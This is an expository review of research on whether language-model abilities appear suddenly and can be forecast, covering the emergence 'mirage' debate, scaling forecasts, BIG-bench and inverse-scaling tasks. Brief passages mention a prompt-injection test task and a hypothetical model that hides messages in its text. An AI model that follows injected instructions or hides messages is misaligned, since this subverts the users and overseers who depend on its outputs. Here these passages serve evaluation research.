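$$\mathbb{Q} = \min_{\hat p \,\in\, \mathcal{F}_b} \mathbb{E}\big[\,S(\hat p, v)\,\big]$$

Here $v$ is the outcome, such as whether an answer is right, and $\hat p$ is the probability that a predictor gave to each possible outcome in advance. $S$ is a penalty for being wrong, and $\mathcal{F}_b$ is the set of predictors that someone can build with a budget $b$ of data, time and computing power. A larger budget allows more predictors, so $\mathbb{Q}$ can only fall or stay the same. Under this definition, a system's unpredictability depends on the predictor's budget, except for any unpredictability that remains when the budget is unlimited.

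The paper illustrates this with imaginary self-driving systems that all do equally well on average. One does badly on winding roads and another in fog. The first will seem erratic to a passenger who checks only the weather forecast, but not to one who has a map.

Some surprise remains even with the best possible prediction if the system involves chance. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, the best prediction is 70%, and its average squared error is still 0.21. Some error also remains when a language model draws its next token at random. That part of the surprise comes from the model as people use it, but it concerns only single answers. It doesn't hide an ability for long, because people can sample many answers and measure how often the model succeeds.

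With more testing, developers would have discovered most of the abilities described so far sooner. A single borrowed prompt revealed the recidivism ability, and players of a text adventure found step-by-step arithmetic within two months. Not knowing about such abilities could still cause harm, because developers release a model based on what they know at the time, and no realistic amount of testing covers everything users might try.

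### Predictability as a design aim

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* treats the problem as one engineers can work on. It argues that developers should put predictability before performance, and that when two systems do equally well on average, the one whose failures people can anticipate is better. The aim is to predict whether an answer will be correct, safe or otherwise acceptable, not how it will be worded, since predicting the wording would defeat the purpose of a system that writes original text.

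One way is to train a second, smaller model on records of where the first one succeeded and failed. In a 2022 experiment the paper describes, researchers used four versions of GPT-3 to tidy up data in spreadsheets and forms. A small predictor estimated GPT-3's chance of success on each item beforehand and rejected items where it was less than 1%. This avoided 46% of the failures and lost only 1.5% of the correct answers. The share of correct results rose from 55.2% across all items to 69.2% among those that remained.

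Language models tend to fail on the questions that humans rate as difficult, so difficulty should be a useful warning. But in practice, according to the paper, people don't use it well to spot wrong answers.

Choosing a more predictable model can mean accepting worse performance, and predictability can't be the only aim, since a model that always fails is perfectly predictable. In a competition in which AI agents navigated an artificial environment, one of the more accurate entries was much harder to predict than a weaker one. A company that sells performance may still prefer the more accurate system, and the incentives that Ganguli and colleagues describe encourage that choice. Where a failure could do serious harm, as with a self-driving car, customers may pay for predictability instead.

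The proposal handles open-ended outputs well but open-ended inputs only partly. To train a predictor, someone has to choose a task, define success and collect results. That works for tidying data because people already want models to do it. But nobody would have trained a predictor of how well a language model forecasts crime before thinking of asking a model to do so. The method shows where a known ability will fail, but someone has to discover the ability first.

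### What became of the five proposals

Ganguli and colleagues end with five recommendations, which have fared very differently since.

1. They wanted governments to give academics more computing power, so that people outside companies could study large models. They pointed out that training one cost between one and ten million dollars, while the Large Hadron Collider had cost five billion. The United States opened a pilot version of a national research resource in 2024, but the cost of the largest models has since risen far above ten million dollars, and companies still build them.
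2. They wanted developers to improve red teaming and publish their methods. Large developers now do it routinely before a release, though Bowman notes that early versions of Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved bizarrely even after extensive testing.
3. They wanted companies and governments to try new forms of oversight, from outside members on company boards to auditing and legislation. The European Union has since passed binding rules for general-purpose models.
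4. They wanted better tools for evaluation, either very broad ones or ones that search for new capabilities. The broad kind arrived quickly, and by 2023 Bowman could cite results on 202 tasks from one shared benchmark, but a fixed set of tasks cannot search for abilities that nobody has put into it.
5. They wanted researchers to find out how often abrupt jumps occur, why, and whether anything gives warning of them. In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues answered that many of the jumps came from the way researchers had scored the models, and Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* reports that the jumps disappeared when they used other measures.

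## Whether abilities appear suddenly and can be forecast

Ganguli and colleagues based their claim about abrupt jumps on three published results. The clearest is for three-digit addition, where versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of the sums right, the 13-billion version got 8%, and the full 175-billion version got 80%. Gopher, a language model from DeepMind, showed a similar pattern on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, where guessing scores 25%. All versions below 6 billion parameters stayed under 30%, while the 280-billion version reached 60%. The third result is for Google models that write short programs. The share of their programs that solved a given problem hardly rose as the models grew a hundredfold, then went from 6% to 13% when the model doubled in size from 68 to 138 billion parameters.

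The third result is the weakest of the three because the score doubled but rose by only seven points. OpenAI trained no version of GPT-3 between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so we can't tell from the addition scores whether the ability improved steadily or all at once between those sizes.

A few months later, in June, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of such cases as examples of emergent abilities, which by their definition smaller models lack and larger ones have. Nobody could therefore have predicted such an ability by extending the smaller models' scores. On a graph, performance stays near chance up to some size and then rises well above it. Their list gives the smallest model in a family that showed each ability:

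| Ability | Model family | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Adding 8-digit numbers with a scratchpad (fine-tuned) | LaMDA | 40 million |
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion |
| Solving word problems better with a chain of thought than without | LaMDA | 68 billion |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion |

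The two results on long addition show how much these sizes depend on the method. A model with 40 million parameters that had learned to write out its working could benefit from doing so on eight-digit sums, while GPT-3 needed over 4,000 times as many parameters to answer shorter ones directly. Wei and colleagues say that the size at which an ability first appears isn't a fixed property of the ability, and that better training data may lower it. In their list, for example, MMLU takes 175 billion parameters in GPT-3 but 70 billion in Chinchilla, a DeepMind model trained on more text.

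### Ten tokens that must all be right

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many sudden jumps in ability come from the scoring rule. Researchers often give a model credit only if its whole answer matches the correct one. If an answer is ten tokens long, and the model gets each token right with the same probability, independently of the others, its chance of getting credit is that probability raised to the tenth power.

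| Chance that one token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 2 | 11% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% |

The number of wrong tokens falls at every step, but the share of perfect answers stays near zero until the model gets about 80% of tokens right, and then rises sharply.

The same arithmetic connects the score to the loss. If the loss on each token of the answer is $\ell$, the model gives the right token a probability of $e^{-\ell}$, so for an answer of $n$ tokens

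$$P(\text{all } n \text{ right}) = \left(e^{-\ell}\right)^n = e^{-n\ell}.$$

Halving the loss therefore changes the score to its square root. With repeated halvings, a score of 0.01% rises to 1%, then 10%, 32% and 56%. The loss falls by the same proportion each time, but a tester with a hundred questions would probably see no correct answers at 0.01% and what looks like a breakthrough at 10%.

Scoring each digit separately removes much of the jump in GPT-3's addition scores. The models with about 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters scored under 1%, 8% and 80%. If each answer has three digits, each independently and equally likely to be right, those scores correspond to getting under 22%, 43% and 93% of the digits right. Digit accuracy then rose by at least 21 points in the doubling from 6 to 13 billion parameters and by about 13 points per doubling from there to 175 billion, so by this rough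 estimate progress was not accelerating.

The scoring rule doesn't fully explain this case, though. Between 13 and 175 billion parameters, the loss per digit in the same calculation falls by about 91%, while the formula that Kaplan and colleagues fitted to average loss gives a fall of 18%. Addition was improving far faster than the average, and nobody could have predicted that from the average-loss curve, however leniently they scored the sums. They would have had to measure addition itself in the smaller models.

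### Changing the score and keeping the answers

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on the GPT-3 models that OpenAI then offered to the public, in four sizes from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones after seeing two worked examples in the prompt. Accuracy on the longer answers showed the familiar sharp rise when scored by exact match. The curve became smooth when the team rescored the same outputs by edit distance, which is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to correct an answer. Because the outputs had not changed, the difference must have come from the scoring rule.

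The researchers also generated more test questions. A model that gets one sum in a thousand right will score zero on a hundred-question test about 90% of the time, so readers will conclude that it can't add. With enough questions, even the smallest models scored above chance by exact match, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that small models lack the ability and large ones have it.

For other model families, "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" had to rely on published results from BIG-bench, a shared collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that Jason Wei had marked by hand appeared under either exact match or a multiple-choice rule that gives full credit if the right option has the highest probability and none otherwise. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often BIG-bench uses those two scoring rules, because most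 jumps would appear under common rules even if the rules didn't cause them. Changing the rule on the same task is a more direct test. For Google's LaMDA models, the jumps under the multiple-choice rule disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer.

Chance may have produced some of the jumps as well. With about 220 tasks, 40 scoring rules and 10 model families, a few curves will look like sudden leaps even if nothing sudden happened. (The paper puts the number of combinations at around a million, but these figures multiply to 88,000.)

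In the last experiments of "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?", Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately made abilities seem to appear suddenly. They trained small autoencoders, which compress and rebuild pictures, and the error in the rebuilt pictures fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they counted a picture as rebuilt only if its error was below a cut-off they had chosen, the networks seemed to gain the ability suddenly. They also trained Transformers to recognise handwritten characters. Accuracy on one character rose gradually, but it seemed to jump when the network had to get every character in a short series right.

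The vision experiments prove that a scoring rule can make smooth improvement look like a sudden jump, but they can't prove that this happened in each language task on the list. Schaeffer and colleagues are more careful than their title suggests, and say that nothing in the paper should be read as a claim that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

The two sides also agreed more than the word "mirage" suggests. Wei and colleagues had already warned that scoring long answers by exact match may make small improvements look like emergence. On six BIG-bench tasks, they found that the loss on the right answer improved at model sizes where the official score didn't change. They considered this explanation incomplete because scores also jumped on classification tasks, which don't require long answers. The disagreement is therefore about tasks like MMLU, where the model picks a single option.

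### Curves that stay flat under a gentler score

Multiple-choice scoring can also hide progress. If a model assigns a probability of 24% to the right option and 26% to a wrong one, it gets no credit, and a shift of two percentage points can give it full credit. If this scoring effect fully explained the jump on MMLU, the probability of the right option should rise steadily across the models that score at chance.

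In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models by pre-training loss instead of size. They trained more than 30 models, from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on twelve tasks. Comparing by loss also let them use snapshots saved during training. At the same loss, a small model trained for a long time and a large one trained briefly scored about the same.

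On eight of the tasks, scores rose from the start as loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese equivalent, and grade-school math word problems in both languages), scores stayed at chance until loss fell to about 2.2, then rose. For MMLU and its Chinese equivalent, the team also plotted the probability the models gave to the correct option, which was flat at losses above 2.2 too.

The Brier score did improve in that range, but it can improve without the model learning anything about the questions. Suppose each question has four options, and each option is correct equally often. A model that always puts 100% on the first option has a squared error of 0 on a quarter of the questions and 2 on the rest, an average of 1.5. A model that gives every option 25% has an error of $0.75^2 + 3 \times 0.25^2 = 0.75$, half as much, though neither model uses the question. According to Du and colleagues,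 0.75 is the best a model can do without using the question, and their models did no better until they passed the threshold.

They propose to redefine emergence accordingly. An ability is emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. With performance measured so that guessing counts as zero,

$$\text{performance} = \begin{cases} f(L) & \text{if } L < \eta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

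where $L$ is the pre-training loss, $\eta$ the threshold, and $f$ rises as the loss falls. Because loss depends on size and data in a known way, each threshold in loss corresponds to a threshold in size for a given amount of data. This accounts for the older observations, and also for small, well-trained models that beat large ones. LLaMA-13B, from Meta, did better on MMLU than GPT-3 with a thirteenth of the parameters.

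This is good evidence that some flat stretches are real. It is not evidence of a leap, because the improvement started abruptly but scores then climbed gradually. The team tried more lenient scoring only on the exam questions. They scored the word problems by exact match, so the flat stretch there may still be partly due to the scoring rule. The value 2.2 can't be applied to models trained on other text.

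Muşat (2024), in *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers*, offers a reason in principle why some abilities need a minimum size. The task is to follow a chain of facts, such as finding c given that a = 3, b = a and c = b. A Transformer passes information between positions in the text once per layer. In a simplified model of this process, the number of facts the last position can collect at most triples with each layer, so a chain of $D$ steps needs at least $\log_3(2D)$ layers. A five-step chain therefore needs three layers, and a network with two can't solve it however long it trains.

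He calls this a very strong counterargument to the mirage claim. It refutes the idea that every jump must come from the scoring, but it explains few of the jumps people have seen. By the same formula, even the smallest version of GPT-3, with twelve layers, could have enough depth for a chain of more than 265,000 steps. The formula gives only the minimum depth, and real networks need more, but nobody has shown that a lack of depth kept the smaller versions of GPT-3 from adding. A model can also get around the limit by writing down intermediate results, which he ruled out by asking for the answer alone.

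His training experiments come closer to showing a real jump. In a 24-layer network, an induction head (the mechanism that continues a sequence seen earlier in the text) appeared abruptly after a long period of slow learning, and heads for the later steps of the chain then formed on top of it. The loss dropped as each head appeared. Because loss is a smooth measure, a harsh scoring rule can't explain the jump. But this jump happened over time within one training run, which doesn't imply that final scores would also jump across a series of increasingly large models.

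Even if the mirage argument's arithmetic is right, people often care about the all-or-nothing score. A telephone number with one wrong digit reaches the wrong person, and a program with one wrong character may not run. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) makes this point about policy, where the question may be whether a model can complete a dangerous task, not how many of the steps it gets right. In the ten-token example, raising per-token accuracy from 80% to 95% takes a user who needs the complete answer from getting it about one time in ten to about six times in ten. The smooth per-token curve is better for forecasting this jump, but the user experiences the sharp change in complete answers.

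### Sudden and unforeseen are different things

Stanford HAI went well beyond the evidence when it claimed, in a heading of its article about the mirage paper, that artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people at most intellectual work) "will be foreseeable". Smooth improvement makes a forecast possible, but somebody still has to choose the task, test the small models and draw the curve, and nobody had done that for predicting recidivism.

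A sudden change can still be predictable. Water boils suddenly, but a cook can tell when it will boil by measuring its temperature. Similarly, predicting an ability depends on finding a quantity that changes before the ability appears.

GPT-3 scored at chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Wei and colleagues recount that OpenAI's researchers suspected the network's design, which reads text only from left to right, and suggested training a model of comparable size that reads in both directions. Google then trained PaLM with the same left-to-right design, and at 540 billion parameters it scored above chance, so the forecast that size alone would not be enough was wrong. The forecast may have been wrong about GPT-3 as well, since Brockman had reported a score of 69% with a different prompt. If so, the ability listed as appearing at 540 billion parameters was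 already available at 175 billion to someone with a better prompt.

### Forecasts from smaller models

A forecaster's task is much easier once small models get a few answers right. OpenAI made the best-known forecast of this kind, for GPT-4, and described it in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Before training finished, it predicted how well the model would do on a set of short Python programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. It didn't extrapolate the plain score. For each problem it estimated the share of attempts that succeed, took the logarithm and averaged over problems, which gave a quantity that followed a power law in training compute $C$:

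$$-\,\text{mean}\big[\log(\text{success rate})\big] = \alpha\, C^{-k}$$

The mirage paper recommends much the same remedy: a smooth measure and enough samples to detect rare successes. The forecast was accurate for most of the problems, but OpenAI had left out the 15 hardest. The method also can't use a problem that the small models never solve, because the logarithm of a zero success rate is undefined.

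The same report describes a task on which extrapolation failed. In "hindsight neglect", the model reads about a bet and its outcome and has to say whether taking the bet was a sensible decision. It should ignore the outcome, because a bad bet can win by luck. Larger models had done worse than smaller ones, apparently because the outcome swayed them more, but GPT-4 reversed this trend and did very well.

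Snell and colleagues found an indirect way to forecast abilities that small models lack entirely. Fine-tuning on a task lets weaker models score above chance, and using more examples extends this to even weaker ones. The researchers fine-tuned snapshots of a 3-billion-parameter model on different amounts of data, found the point where scores rose above chance for each amount, and fitted a curve to these points. They then extended the curve down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt to forecast when a model would manage the task without fine-tuning, and checked the forecast against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

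The method worked only when the models were already fairly close to the turning point. On MMLU and grade-school word problems, they could predict that point from models trained with about a quarter of the compute needed to reach it. On a test of common sense and one of grammar, they needed about half. They also forecast, but couldn't check, that larger LLaMA 2 models trained on the same data would probably begin to solve a hard set of programming problems at about 325 billion parameters. The largest LLaMA 2 has 70 billion and solved 0.16% of them.

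Snell and colleagues compare their fourfold forecasting range with OpenAI's thousandfold range and call for more progress. The comparison is a little unfair to their own work, because OpenAI was predicting further improvement in something its small models could already do.

### What the methods of 2026 achieve

Since then, researchers have produced many formulas for predicting task scores, but Lourie and colleagues found in 2025 that only a minority extrapolate reliably. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites this result in explaining why the problem remains open. It adds that most methods need either a family of models at several sizes or scores already well above zero, and a developer with a new design may have neither. It also cites work from 2023 in which models with nearly the same loss differed substantially on tasks. That finding limits how far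 results from Du's models generalise, since those models shared a single architecture and training text.

Post-training makes abilities even harder to forecast. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that accuracy often follows a simple law under controlled conditions, but that models trained with similar amounts of compute vary widely because post-training often brings out latent abilities. A forecaster who knows only the compute budget doesn't know how well the developer will bring out those abilities.

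Some tasks improve steadily with scale, others level off and a few get worse, so *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) uses a small neural network to predict the rest of the curve instead of a chosen formula. The network was trained on the records of openly available models, and its inputs are a model's scores so far and its losses on individual tokens. On 66 tasks its average error was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard S-shaped formula, and it also worked on kinds of models absent from its training data. But because it relies on earlier scores, a long flat stretch at zero gives it less information.

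*Hinted Scaling Laws* (Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) takes tests on which weak models score zero and adds larger and larger hints until even those models score above zero. A hint might be the first 30% of a worked solution, or the whole solution with 70% of the words blanked out. Scores rise smoothly as the hint grows, and a larger hint has much the same effect as a larger model.

An example shows how this yields a forecast. Suppose a model solves 2% of the problems when shown half of each solution and 12% when shown three quarters. A model trained with a tenth of the compute needs to see three quarters to solve 2%. Seeing another quarter of the solution therefore helps as much as a tenfold increase in compute. If that relationship holds, a model trained with a thousand times the first model's compute should solve 12% with no hint. Both models used to make this forecast might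 have scored zero on the original test.

In its simplest version, the law they fit is

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a + bC + kH)}},$$

where $C$ is the logarithm of the compute and $H$ the size of the hint. Fitting it to small models at many hint levels gives the constants $a$, $b$ and $k$, and setting $H$ to zero gives the forecast. The full version adds a floor and a ceiling.

One test of the hinting method used Delphi, a series of models trained with budgets from $3 \times 10^{18}$ to $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations. On grade-school word problems without hints, scores stay at their lowest level until about $10^{22}$ operations. A formula that used hinted scores from models trained with up to $10^{20}$ operations predicted the largest model's score, 25.9%, to within three points. An ordinary formula fitted to the same models was 13 points too low, and still 12 points too low when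 fitted to models up to $10^{22}$. The hinted forecast used a third kind of hint, in which a helper model that can see the solution influences each word the tested model writes. Across all the model families and tests in the study, which included competition mathematics and a very hard set of expert questions, hinting cut the median forecast error from 21 points to 4.3.

That forecast spans a thousandfold increase in scale for an ability the small models barely show, far beyond what Snell's team managed two years earlier. It weakens the claim in the 2022 definition that nobody can predict an emergent ability from smaller models, although those models' plain scores may still be useless for prediction. However, the larger models already existed, so nobody has yet shown that the method works before a model is trained, as OpenAI did with its own forecasts for GPT-4. Half the forecasts also missed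 by more than 4.3 points, which matters little for a mathematics score but could matter a great deal for a dangerous task on which even a score of 5% is too high.

Van Adrichem and colleagues hope that such laws will help safety teams anticipate when larger models will acquire dangerous capabilities. To make a forecast with one of these laws, a team needs a set of problems and a correct solution to each. It can therefore forecast a model's ability to carry out an attack only if the team's own experts already know how to do it.

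### Forecasts by people

Forecasters outside the laboratories usually have to predict what models will be able to do by a given date, instead of with a given amount of compute. They therefore have to guess how much money companies will spend and which new techniques those companies will find, as well as what a model of a given size can do.

In 2021 Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict progress on four benchmarks. At the time, the best model solved about 7% of the problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The forecasters expected about 13% by the end of June 2022 and about 50% only in 2025. Google's Minerva, announced at the end of June 2022, scored 50.3%. On MMLU, the forecasters expected 57%, and the best model reached 67.5%.

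The model's size explains only part of the forecasters' error on MATH. Google had also given a version of PaLM extra training on scientific and mathematical text, had it write out its steps, and taken the most common answer from many attempts. Some of this had not yet happened when the forecasters made their predictions, but players of AI Dungeon had already been getting GPT-3 to write out its steps for a year.

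Experts have continued to err in this direction. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, wrote in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. But the forecasters overestimated progress on one of Steinhardt's four questions, which asked how well image classifiers would withstand pictures subtly altered to fool them.

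## Shared benchmarks built to find out what large models can do

Steinhardt's forecasters could predict scores on MATH and MMLU because he and other researchers had already written those tests. A benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) usually comes from a single research group and covers the skills that group studies. This works for a program with one job, such as translation, but a language model accepts any text, and no single team can guess everything it might do. Researchers therefore began asking many people to contribute tasks, hoping that together they would think of more.

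### BIG-bench

The best-known of these benchmarks is BIG-bench, short for Beyond the Imitation Game Benchmark, which Srivastava and colleagues published in 2022. Anyone could propose a task in a public code repository, and 450 authors from 132 institutions contributed 204 tasks, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). Some tasks cover school subjects such as physics. In others, the model has to name a film from a row of emoji, match Swedish proverbs to German ones, or recognise a handwritten digit drawn in text characters.

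The organisers wanted tasks that people believed to be beyond language models. Human experts should score close to 100 on a scale where 0 means poor performance and 100 means very good performance. *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the best models averaged under 20 in 2022. This low average reflects the contributors' choice of hard tasks more than the models' abilities.

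BIG-bench also covers many model sizes, so each task comes with a curve and not just a score. Two numbers summarise the curve. Linearity is high if performance improves reliably as models grow, and "breakthroughness" is high if models learn the task only beyond some critical size. For a task on which larger models do better, with scores $y_1, y_2, \dots$ in order of model size, breakthroughness is

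$$B = \frac{\max_i y_i - \min_i y_i}{\sqrt{\text{median}_i\,(y_{i+1}-y_i)^2}},$$

the total improvement divided by the typical change from one size to the next. If five models score 5, 15, 25, 35 and 45, the total improvement is 40 and the typical change is 10, so $B$ is 4. If they score 2, 3, 4, 5 and 45, the total is 43 and the typical change is 1, so $B$ is 43. The formula uses whatever scores it receives, so a harsh scoring rule can produce a high value even if the underlying skill improved smoothly.

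The 450 contributors are few compared with the number of people who use a popular model. They also came from the research community, and their tasks may not resemble what people ask of models in daily life.

### Predicting scores from other scores

BIG-bench put enough results in one place for researchers to check how much of a model's performance was predictable. In *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023) collected 56,143 records from the benchmark. Each record lists the model's family and number of parameters, the task, the number of worked examples in the prompt (zero to five) and the score. The records cover 313 tasks, counting subtasks separately, and 51 models from six families, including GPT-3, PaLM and Gopher.

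The team hid some of the records, trained a small neural network on the rest and had it predict the hidden scores. They measured its success by the share of variance explained,

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (\hat y_i - y_i)^2}{\sum_i (\bar y - y_i)^2},$$

where $y_i$ is a true score, $\hat y_i$ the predicted one and $\bar y$ the average of all the hidden scores. A predictor that always guesses the average gets 0, and a perfect one gets 1. The result depended heavily on which records they hid:

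| Hidden records | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| A random selection | 95% |
| All results for randomly chosen pairs of a model family and a task | 89% |
| All results of several model families on a whole group of tasks | 86% |
| All results of the largest GPT-3 model | 70% |
| All results of the largest PaLM model | 15% |

The 95% is less impressive than it sounds, because a predictor that has seen a model's scores on a task with one and three worked examples can place the score for two somewhere in between. Even a crude method using only the model's average performance and the task's average difficulty explained 71% of the variance in the random selection.

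Emergent tasks were only slightly harder to predict than others in the random selection, at 94% against 95%. One of the most predictable tasks was a form of modified arithmetic that BIG-bench had marked as showing a sharp breakthrough. Ye and colleagues suspect that the predictor's training data included the same jump in other models or with other numbers of examples. If so, predicting it was much easier than predicting a jump that nobody has observed.

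The 86% comes from a harder test, but one that still used familiar tasks. When the researchers hid PaLM's results on a group of tasks, for instance, the predictor could still learn from PaLM's results on other tasks and from other model families' results on the hidden ones. This resembles the position of a developer who has run a new model on part of a widely used benchmark and wants to estimate its results on the rest.

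The method can't predict results for a task that nobody has run on any model. The predictor receives each task only as a label, without a description or sample questions, so for a new task it has no past results to work from. The team also removed all tasks on which every model had scored zero. This makes sense for predicting differences between models, but the study therefore can't show whether anyone could have foreseen the first success on such a task.

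The predictor also did poorly on new, larger models. For the largest PaLM model, its typical error was 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, far too large to be useful. When it could learn from a tenth of that model's results, the share of variance it explained rose from 15% to 68%, so a little testing of the new model was more useful than tens of thousands of results from older ones. The predictor often overestimated performance, and in several cases it forecast an emergent ability that did not appear.

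### BIG-Bench Hard

Later in 2022, Suzgun and colleagues selected the BIG-bench tasks on which no model had beaten the average human rater and called them BIG-Bench Hard. According to *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023), they also dropped tasks with more than three parts, fewer than 103 examples, no human scores, or answers that software could not mark as right or wrong. That left 23 tasks, such as working out dates and evaluating logical expressions. The benchmark has 6,511 questions, with at most 250 per part.

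Earlier tests of the selected tasks had asked models for their answers directly. Suzgun and colleagues instead gave the models worked examples with written reasoning steps. PaLM then beat the average human rater on 10 of the 23 tasks, and Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, did so on 17. Within months of BIG-bench's release, tasks that had seemed out of reach proved feasible for models that already existed.

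*BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), which introduced a more difficult successor, points out that 8 of the 23 tasks have only two possible answers and another 5 have at most five, so guessing gives a fairly high score. The questions are also short, about 700 characters on average, whereas real problems often involve reading much more.

BIG-Bench Hard is also a poor guide to the rest of BIG-bench. Ye and colleagues looked for small sets of tasks that could predict a new model family's scores on all the others. Eight well-chosen tasks, or 16 picked at random, did this as well as the 24 BIG-Bench Hard tasks in their data. In one comparison, estimates based on BIG-Bench Hard put a Google model with 2 billion parameters ahead of one of the smaller versions of GPT-3. In the full results, however, the GPT-3 model did better on 30% of the tasks and worse on 14%, and the two tied on the rest.

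As Ye and colleagues acknowledge, Suzgun's team did not design the set for this purpose, but many laboratories used it as a general measure of reasoning. Tasks chosen because models fail them tend to resemble one another, and varied tasks worked better. This favours using a broad and somewhat random collection, rather than a hard one, to find out what a new model can do.

### Tasks on which larger models do worse

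BIG-bench's contributors mostly looked for abilities that models would gain as they grew. The Inverse Scaling Prize asked the public for tasks on which models do worse as they grow, and McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) report the results in *Inverse Scaling*. They reasoned that training rewards a model for predicting human text, and that on some tasks a better prediction is a worse answer. Only a few such tasks were known, so they offered a third prize of $5,000, a second prize of $20,000 and a grand prize of $100,000 for finding more.

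Entrants had to submit at least 300 examples, with graphs showing how GPT-3 models of different sizes did on them. The organisers then ran the tasks on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, which entrants could not have used to pick their examples. They also had people check the answers, because marking right answers as wrong can make larger models look worse. In two rounds, they received 99 entries and awarded 11 third prizes, but no entry met the criteria for a higher prize.

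Four explanations seem to cover the winning tasks. In some tasks, the model follows text it remembers instead of the instruction. For example, one task asks the model to repeat sentences exactly, including one in which "priors" is misspelled as "prios", and larger models are more likely to correct the spelling. In another task, larger models seem to have picked up a human error in logic. Given "if P then Q" and the fact that Q is false, they fail to conclude that P is false.

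Other tasks contain an easier task that a model may do instead. NeQA adds the word "not" to ordinary quiz questions, which changes the right answer, but a model may still answer the original question. Finally, the worked examples in a prompt can be correct but misleading. In "hindsight neglect", the task on which GPT-4 later reversed the trend, every sensible bet in the examples happens to win and every foolish one to lose, so a model may learn to judge bets by their outcome and get the last question wrong.

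Most of these declines appeared in the majority of model families, so they were not specific to GPT-3. However, *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) tested the winning tasks on PaLM and found that performance on six of the eleven improved again at the largest model sizes.

Accuracy could fall and then rise with model size if a task contains a hidden easier one. For example, take a two-option quiz with "not" added to the questions. A very small model gets half of them right by chance. A larger model can answer the original questions but doesn't account for the "not", so it scores below chance. An even larger model does account for it. If this explanation is right, the fall in accuracy reflected growing knowledge, and extrapolating from it would have led someone to predict failure just before the model succeeded.

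Adding a single worked example to the prompt also made the performance curves for all of the declining tasks U-shaped or flat, and adding written reasoning steps made many of the U-shaped curves rise steadily with model size. But someone had to write the examples and steps for each task, which is only possible once people know that the task is a problem.

Some trends also reversed for the worse as models grew. One winning entry tests prompt injection, in which the text a model is given to process contains an instruction that the model has been told to ignore. Performance improved with model size up to a point, then declined. McKenzie and colleagues also show GPT-4 still correcting a spelling mistake that it should have copied. They conclude that even the direction of a trend among smaller models may not hold for larger ones.

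### What a fixed test can miss

Contributors to a benchmark have to think of a task before anyone can test a model on it. Holtzman and colleagues argue that researchers can therefore use benchmarks to find hints of new behaviour, but not to discover it. If a model does well on one summarising test and badly on another, researchers know where to look, but they can't learn from the scores what the model is doing differently.

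Their example is prompting. Before GPT-2, people usually tested a pre-trained model by fine-tuning it on each task and recording the score. They could have run any number of these tests without learning that putting "TL;DR:" after an article makes the model write a summary. In their account, researchers noticed this by looking at the text GPT-2 produced, and only then measured it. This oversimplifies a little, since GPT-2's makers had trained it partly to see whether it would pick up tasks from web text, but they are right about the fine-tuning tests.

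A program can also score well without using the skill a benchmark is meant to test. In one well-known benchmark, a program reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. Researchers later found that programs could do well by reading only the second sentence.

Holtzman and colleagues also imagine a new model that can hide messages in its text while doing another task. Existing benchmarks probably wouldn't test for this. Adding one new test wouldn't be enough, because people would want to know whether the model can do it in poems, computer code and every other kind of task. Testing ten such behaviours across 200 existing tasks would mean checking 2,000 combinations. Holtzman and colleagues grant that benchmarks remain the best way to compare models between laboratories.

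The objection is strongest against a test that one team writes once. It is weaker against an open call, because contributors may think of things that the developers did not. Entrants to the Inverse Scaling Prize, for example, found failures that the organisers had not listed. But every contributor still has to think of the task, write hundreds of examples and supply the answers, so noticing a model do something odd in conversation is not enough for a submission.

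### Models that write the tests

Researchers have also used language models to propose tests, which is much cheaper than asking people. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, call one model the scientist and the model under test the subject. The same model can play both parts. The method repeats four steps:

1. The scientist looks at a sample of the tasks found so far and proposes a new kind of task, written as a short program with instructions and a scoring rule.
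2. It checks how the subject does on a draft and adjusts the difficulty.
3. It compares the proposal with the most similar earlier tasks and discards it unless it is "interestingly new".
4. The subject attempts the task several times. Consistent success goes into the archive as a capability and consistent failure as a weakness.

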